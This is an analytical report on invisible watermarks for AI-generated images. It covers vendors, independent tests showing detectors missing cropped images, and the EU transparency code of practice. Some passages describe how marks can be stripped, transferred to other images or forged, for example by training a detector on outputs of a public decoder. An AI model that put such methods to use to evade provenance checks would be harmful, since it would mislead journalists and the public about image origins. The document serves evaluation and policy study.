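Imatag called all these edits attacks, but someone could make any of them without intending to remove a watermark. Someone who crops a picture, brightens it and sends it through a messaging app may do similar damage. The severe result is therefore hard to reconcile with the company's general claim that its mark survives cropping, resizing and compression. The claim may be true for each edit alone, but a buyer needs to know whether the mark survives several edits combined.

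Imatag ran this test itself, chose the edits and presented the results as curves. Every image came from one generator, although most of Imatag's customers mark photographs. The test included no competitor's commercial watermark, and DCTDWT was easy to beat. Still, Imatag's other results are more believable because it published one in which its main product did not perform best.

The figures date from early 2024, and lamark may have changed since. In June 2026 IMATAG's page on Hugging Face still listed the decoders from December 2023 and the public detector from January 2024, and the image demonstration showed only a runtime error. Anyone buying the watermark now would need to ask for newer results, preferably from tests on their own pictures.

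### What a private key protects

IMATAG wrote that the fixed key alone made its demonstration insecure. Anyone could run photographs through the published decoder and train a detector on the results. Stable Diffusion's unmarked decoder also made it easy to damage the mark severely or transfer it from one image to another. IMATAG's own detector missed marks in images that had been rotated or mirrored, though running it again on a flipped copy would catch the mirrored ones.

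The company advised using several secret keys and changing them often. Ideally each image would have its own key, like a one-time password, but the detector would then have to try every key ever used. Even if the false positive rate were 1 in a trillion per key, testing a billion keys would raise the overall rate to about 1 in 1,000.

Separate keys keep customers apart, but they offer less protection if someone steals the supplier's full detector, which can read the signal in any marked image. If lamark shares this design, one stolen detector could expose every customer's watermark. A customer who switches from Google to Imatag still has to trust a company to keep its software secure.

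Imatag found a way to let the public check the demonstration images without releasing the full detector. It trained a smaller network to recognise only the mark in those images. The smaller network learned to imitate the full detector on marked images but only to report no mark on unmarked ones, so that it would reveal less about how the full detector works. To get p-values, Imatag compared each new image's score with stored scores for a million Flickr photographs, much as Google does for SynthID, so the method cannot measure p-values much below 1 in a million.

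A supplier could offer the same arrangement to an AI company that wants a public label, while keeping its leak-tracing customers' keys private. The AI company would have to accept that attackers could study the public detector.

### Digimarc's tools and its turn to retail

Digimarc has gone further than Imatag in trying to get other companies to read its marks. In January 2024 it offered free access to its tools for embedding and detecting watermarks to content platforms and to makers of cameras, phones, computers and chips, Gilbane reported. A manufacturer could then mark a picture on the device before anyone published it. A month earlier Digimarc had released an open-source Chrome extension that adds a small pin to web images with Content Credentials.

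Digimarc also sells image protection directly to rights holders, including web searches for marked copies. Its *Your Digital Assets Are At Risk* promotes the mark as a way to restrict AI training on protected pictures and to "help blunt a fair use defense" by AI companies. A watermark cannot stop an AI company from training on a picture. It might help the owner argue that the company ignored a copyright notice, but a court would have to accept that argument.

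Digimarc's recent growth has come mainly from other products. In October 2025, Digimarc (2025) highlighted gift cards and product authentication, including work for a tobacco company in a sixth country, and described digital authentication as a "nascent and exciting market". On its next earnings call, Digimarc said it had signed up an AI content-generation company and licensed patents to two of the world's largest technology companies, but it did not name any of the three. The patent deals suggest that its inventions matter to AI developers, but not that those developers use its watermark.

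By August 2026 Digimarc had a new chief executive, Paul Carreiro, and planned to narrow its focus. Carreiro pointed to growing interest from retailers and makers of consumer goods, and to more than 25 years of work with central banks against counterfeiting. Digimarc (2026) reported that annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, had fallen from $15.9 million to $11.6 million in twelve months. One contract ended and another was reduced, which removed $5.7 million, more than a third of the earlier total, and new business replaced only part of it. The company had $8.8 million in cash and investments at the end of June and had used $1 million in the quarter.

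These figures matter to anyone who plans to mark images for decades. If a supplier closes or drops a product, its customers may lose the only software that can read their marks. A buyer can reduce that risk by negotiating a right to keep the detector. Google could also abandon SynthID, but it needs the watermark for its own products and, unlike an outside supplier, doesn't depend on customers paying for it.

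### Steg.AI and Truepic

Eric Wengrowski and a partner founded Steg.AI out of university research in 2019, after Wengrowski completed a doctorate in computer vision and watermarking. He told Quartz that investors at the time gave watermarking companies "cockeyed looks" and thought of the technology as something from the 1990s. Deepfakes and the White House's support for watermarking changed their minds. Wengrowski listed AI companies, photographers, camera makers, businesses and governments among his customers. Some want to identify images as synthetic and others want to show that theirs are real, so Steg.AI offers much the same service as Imatag.

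Steg.AI also competes with Imatag in leak tracing. SiliconANGLE's *Steg.AI launches web app to simplify digital content protection for enterprises* (2024) describes a service in which staff drag files into a browser window, mark them, share them and later trace a leaked copy. The embedding technique is called Light Field Messaging, and customers can add Content Credentials. The article repeats the company's claim that the marks survive screenshots, cropping and compression, but gives no detection rates. It puts Steg.AI's funding at $5 million.

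Truepic starts with a signed record of an image rather than a watermark in its pixels. With the chipmaker Qualcomm, it developed a way for a phone to sign a photograph when it is taken, as Fritz describes. Truepic can also sign synthetic images, and in October 2023 it presented two demonstrations on Hugging Face. One attached Content Credentials to images from several open models, and the other added a Steg.AI watermark to similar images. Truepic (2023) called this the first public showcase of credentials and watermarks combined. Wengrowski described the work as "uncharted waters" and said it would inform later designs.

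In the combined version, a program used a certificate from Truepic to sign each image on the server just after the model generated it. If the credentials later disappeared, the watermark led back to a stored, signed copy, according to Truepic's *Identifying AI-generated content from open source models*. Recovering the whole image, rather than only a label, lets a viewer compare it with the copy in circulation and see what someone has changed. If an attacker has transferred the watermark to an unrelated photograph, the two pictures will not match. Truepic described the combination as much more robust but gave no measurements, and a small demonstration could not show how well the lookup would work across millions of images.

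Imatag supports the same combination. In a statement welcoming a World Privacy Forum report that cited the company, Imatag (2025) listed watermarking among the ways to keep provenance records from getting lost and offered to help others adopt the C2PA standard. The standard creates demand for these suppliers because watermarks can solve the problem of stripped metadata.

It also adds expense, data and new dependencies. Fritz notes that signing certificates can be expensive and that a credential often exceeds 10 kilobytes, sometimes more than the image itself. When a record is stored on a company's server, the company can see who is checking which picture. A journalist who chose an independent supplier to avoid sending a sensitive image to Google could still reveal an interest in it by looking up its credentials. Fritz prefers systems that let people check a record without contacting a central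 server. One alternative he describes, the Secure Evidence Attribution Label, publishes signers' public keys through the internet's domain name system, so people can verify an image without contacting the signer's company.

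## Whether watermarks are reliable enough to label AI images

Most performance figures for watermarks come from the companies that make them. In 2026 journalists and independent researchers tested several marks that AI developers use or publish, and the results mostly fell short of the developers' claims.

### What outsiders found

In July 2026 Reuters generated 40 pictures with Meta's newly launched Muse Image and submitted them to Meta's checking tool, which recognised all 40. When Reuters cropped each picture to roughly a third or a half of its size, the tool missed 55% of them, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. Meta had promised that its Content Seal watermark would stay intact "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted". Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

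Because the sample was only 40 pictures, the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 71%, but even 38% is too high to fit the promise. AI or Not, which sells software for recognising AI images, ran a similar test on 205 Meta pictures and reported that Meta's tool caught 35% of the cropped copies and its own software caught 98%. The company had an obvious commercial reason to publish that comparison, and the 98% means little without the rate at which its software flags real photographs as AI. Its figure for Meta is close to the 45% that Reuters found.

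Meta's paper *The Stable Signature* had reported far better results after harsher crops. Content Seal may use a different method, and a company's published research is a poor guide to how its product behaves.

The security researcher Neal Krawetz tested SynthID, Adobe's TrustMark and Meta's Stable Signature. According to NeuronFeed's *Meta's Stable Signature watermark fails accuracy tests*, he found that SynthID's detector caught about 95% of marked images, compared with a claimed 99.97%, which means it missed about 500 in 10,000 instead of 3. He also found that TrustMark had a false positive rate of 10–20% and that Stable Signature fell short of its claimed accuracy. NeuronFeed's summary gives no error rate for Stable Signature, and no sample sizes or procedure for any of the three.

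The small sample probably doesn't explain the SynthID result. A detector that caught 99.97% of marked images would have only about a 0.6% chance of missing any in a set of 20. The choice of images matters more. Google can leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked, and a tester who included some would count them as misses even though the detector had worked. Pictures that had passed through several websites would also score worse than fresh ones. Google's published benchmark covers SynthID-O, the version for partners, so Krawetz may have compared one version's results with the published figures for another.

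NeuronFeed compares TrustMark's false positive rate with Adobe's claim of 96% bit accuracy, but both figures could be right, because bit accuracy is the share of the payload that the detector reads correctly from marked images. If Krawetz's false positive rate is right, TrustMark would be unusable by itself as an AI label, because it would wrongly flag at least 100,000 of every million real photographs. It would do less harm as a pointer to stored Content Credentials, since a false match would usually lead to no record.

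Krawetz has a stake in this debate because he created the Secure Evidence Attribution Label, the signature scheme that Fritz describes as an alternative to C2PA. It signs metadata and hides nothing in the pixels, so it is not a direct substitute for a watermark, but it is a competing way to establish where an image came from. His stake doesn't make his numbers wrong, and someone without one could check them by repeating the tests on a public set of images.

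In *Warning*, published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) found that Google's Gemini app could give wrong answers about whether a file carried SynthID. When he asked about a video he was investigating, the app reported a watermark, then contradicted that result for the same file. Under certain conditions it consistently gave false positives and false negatives, and Schenk suspected that it was mixing up results within a chat. The fault may well lie in the chatbot rather than the watermark or its detector. A wrong answer misleads a journalist who relies on it either way, and a benchmark of the detector alone would not reveal the problem.

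No outsider appears to have published a comparable test of Imatag, Digimarc or Steg.AI. Such tests are difficult because the companies' embedders and detectors are mostly available only to customers, but a prospective customer could run one during a trial. Fritz suggests measuring detection again after JPEG compression at quality 75 and 50, blurring, resizing and an 80% central crop. The crop should be harsher, given what happened to Content Seal. The customer should also submit unmarked pictures. If 3,000 of them produce no false alarm, the customer can be about 95% confident that the false positive rate for similar pictures is below 1 in 1,000.

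### Removal and forgery

Researchers have shown that a determined person can remove many invisible watermarks with little visible damage to the image, and can add valid-looking marks to images that should not carry them. Fritz expects a continuing arms race because he thinks formal guarantees of security are unlikely.

Google largely accepts this. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that it had not built its text watermark to stop motivated adversaries, and its image researchers call perfect security impossible. Google and OpenAI both warn that altering an image can defeat their checking tools. Defenders of watermarking answer that most people who share AI pictures are not trying to hide anything, so a mark that survives saving, cropping and posting will label a great many images. Fritz also thinks watermarks can reduce casual misuse, since removing one takes extra effort and probably degrades the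 picture.

This is a good defence, but it relies on a watermark surviving ordinary handling, such as cropping a picture before posting it, and Content Seal did not meet that standard.

The removal of watermarks is also a less serious objection than it seems, because someone who wants an unmarked fake can use a generator that adds no mark. A stronger watermark on Google's images would matter only if marked generators made much more convincing pictures than unmarked ones.

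Forgery is the more serious objection to a public label. A false AI mark on a genuine photograph of a massacre would let the people responsible dismiss it as synthetic. Fritz warns about this and suggests combining legal penalties with technical checks. A news photographer whose camera signs its pictures can produce the signed original, but a bystander who filmed the same event on an ordinary phone usually can't, and may have no way to rebut a positive result from a detector the public trusts.

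Fritz favors companies publishing their watermarking methods over keeping them secret. He prefers schemes that stay secure even when an attacker knows how they work.

Some participants in Fritz's consultation proposed making it illegal to remove a watermark. Others pointed out that new compression software could then be illegal because it removed watermarks by accident, unless its developers designed it to preserve every watermark in use.

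### What a missing mark means

ADM+S's *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* points out that a SynthID detector looks only for watermarks. A negative result may therefore mean that the picture is a real photograph, that its generator added no mark or a different one, or that editing destroyed the mark.

How much a negative result tells a platform depends on how many AI images carry a mark that it can detect. Let a be the share of the platform's images that AI made, c the share of those that carry a detectable scheme's mark, and d the share of these marks that the detector finds. If there are no false alarms, the share of AI images among those with no detected mark is

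a(1 − cd) / (1 − acd).

If AI made 20% of the images, 60% of those carry a mark, and the detector finds 95% of the marks, a negative result lowers the probability that an image is AI-made from 20% to 9.7%. Raising the detection rate to 99.97% lowers that probability only to 9.1%. Raising the share of AI images that carry a mark to 95%, with the detection rate still at 95%, lowers it to 2.4%. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that the gap Krawetz reported in SynthID matters much less for labelling than the number of generators that add no mark.

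That number was large before the European rules took effect. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generation systems and found that only a minority marked their images adequately. Coverage has since improved, with OpenAI and Apple adopting SynthID.

The calculation also assumes a typical image. Someone who sets out to deceive will either use a generator that adds no watermark or make sure the watermark is gone, so a negative result is almost no help in judging whether an image already under suspicion is AI-generated.

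Fritz discusses the "implied truth effect", in which labelling some AI images can lead people who are used to seeing the labels to assume that an unlabelled image is real. A platform could reduce this risk by reporting that it found no mark it can read, and explaining that this does not mean the image is genuine.

### The European duty

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act is meant to close the coverage gap. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. That qualification leaves a lot of room for argument about whether a mark that survives compression but not cropping complies.

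The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 under the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?*. That deadline has passed. But people will still have copies of older open models on their computers, and these will keep producing unmarked pictures whatever the law requires of the companies that released them.

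In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code on how to meet the duty. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, assumes that in most cases no single technique is good enough. Fritz had also found no complete solution for all contexts in his study for the Commission. The Code therefore requires at least two layers of marking for images: digitally signed metadata, such as Content Credentials, and an invisible watermark. It makes an exception for some closed products that images cannot leave. In future, a company may use a single technique if it can prove to regulators that the technique works equally well.

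Both layers can still fail at once. A tightly cropped screenshot never contains the original metadata, and the crop may destroy the watermark too.

Companies can also keep a record of everything they generate, or store a compact description of each image, and compare later uploads with these records. The Code treats this as optional and not sufficient by itself. Fritz doubts that it would work for images at scale, because a real photograph and an AI-edited version of it can be almost identical.

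The Code allows AI companies to buy their watermark and detector from a specialist, which lets suppliers such as Imatag enter this market. The AI company can rely on the supplier's test results but stays legally responsible for its output. It must also provide a free detector, and make it public if the public may see its images. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run.

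Under the Code, regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers must get free access with no limit on the number of requests. Google has signed the Code, so it will have to exempt these groups from the limits on its public site or give them another route. Researchers could then measure SynthID's false positive rate themselves.

The Code also deals with two problems with existing detectors. To help people tell retouched photographs from invented scenes, Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to record the kind of edit, such as the removal of an object, in the metadata. If a company retires its detector, the replacement must still find the old marks. A signatory that closes down without a replacement must give the detector it developed to the authorities, but need not give it to former customers.

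### How much the Code can enforce

Under the Code, marking systems should withstand ordinary changes such as compression, cropping, mirroring, rotation, screenshots, and printing and scanning. Companies also have to assess how well their systems resist deliberate attempts to remove or forge marks. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company tests its system against its own benchmarks, and regulators can review the results.

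This is the Code's main weakness. Meta would have trouble defending a 55% miss rate after cropping, but regulators have no agreed figure to compare it with. A company could also pass its own test by choosing gentle crops. Fritz recommended that the Commission or another body regularly sample images in circulation and publish how many AI-made ones carry working marks. That would be much better evidence than internal tests, and it would cover images from companies that add no mark.

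Detectors also have to work together. By February 2, 2027, signatories must adopt at least one way of connecting them:

- a standard interface that sends an image to the relevant companies' detectors and returns their results in a common form;
- a publicly readable signal in the image that tells software which detector to use;
- a shared detector run by a group of companies, which any other signatory can join;
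- another arrangement that connects detectors equally well.

A journalist could then check a picture in one place instead of visiting the sites of Google, Meta and every other developer. Each option has a drawback. Sending a confidential picture to several companies exposes it to all of them, unless the software can send something less revealing. A publicly readable signal avoids unnecessary queries by identifying which detector to use, but it has to survive editing as well as the watermark does. A shared detector is the easiest to use, but it would be an attractive target for attackers because a flaw in it could affect every participant's marks.

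The European Commission listed 266 signatories on November 18, 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and detection, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators. Suppliers of marking technology can also sign that section, as Trufo and Resemble.ai have. The list did not include Imatag, Digimarc, Steg.AI or Truepic, or the image-generator developers Adobe, Midjourney and Stability AI.

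A company's absence from the Code's list of signatories doesn't show why it didn't sign or that it broke the law. Article 50(2) binds AI providers whether or not they sign, and it places no marking duty on companies that only supply the technology. Signing makes it simpler to show compliance, but Bontcheva and colleagues note that it is not conclusive proof. An AI company can still choose Imatag's watermark. If it has signed the Code, it will need test results from Imatag that can pass a regulator's review, and a detector that it can connect to the other detectors by February.
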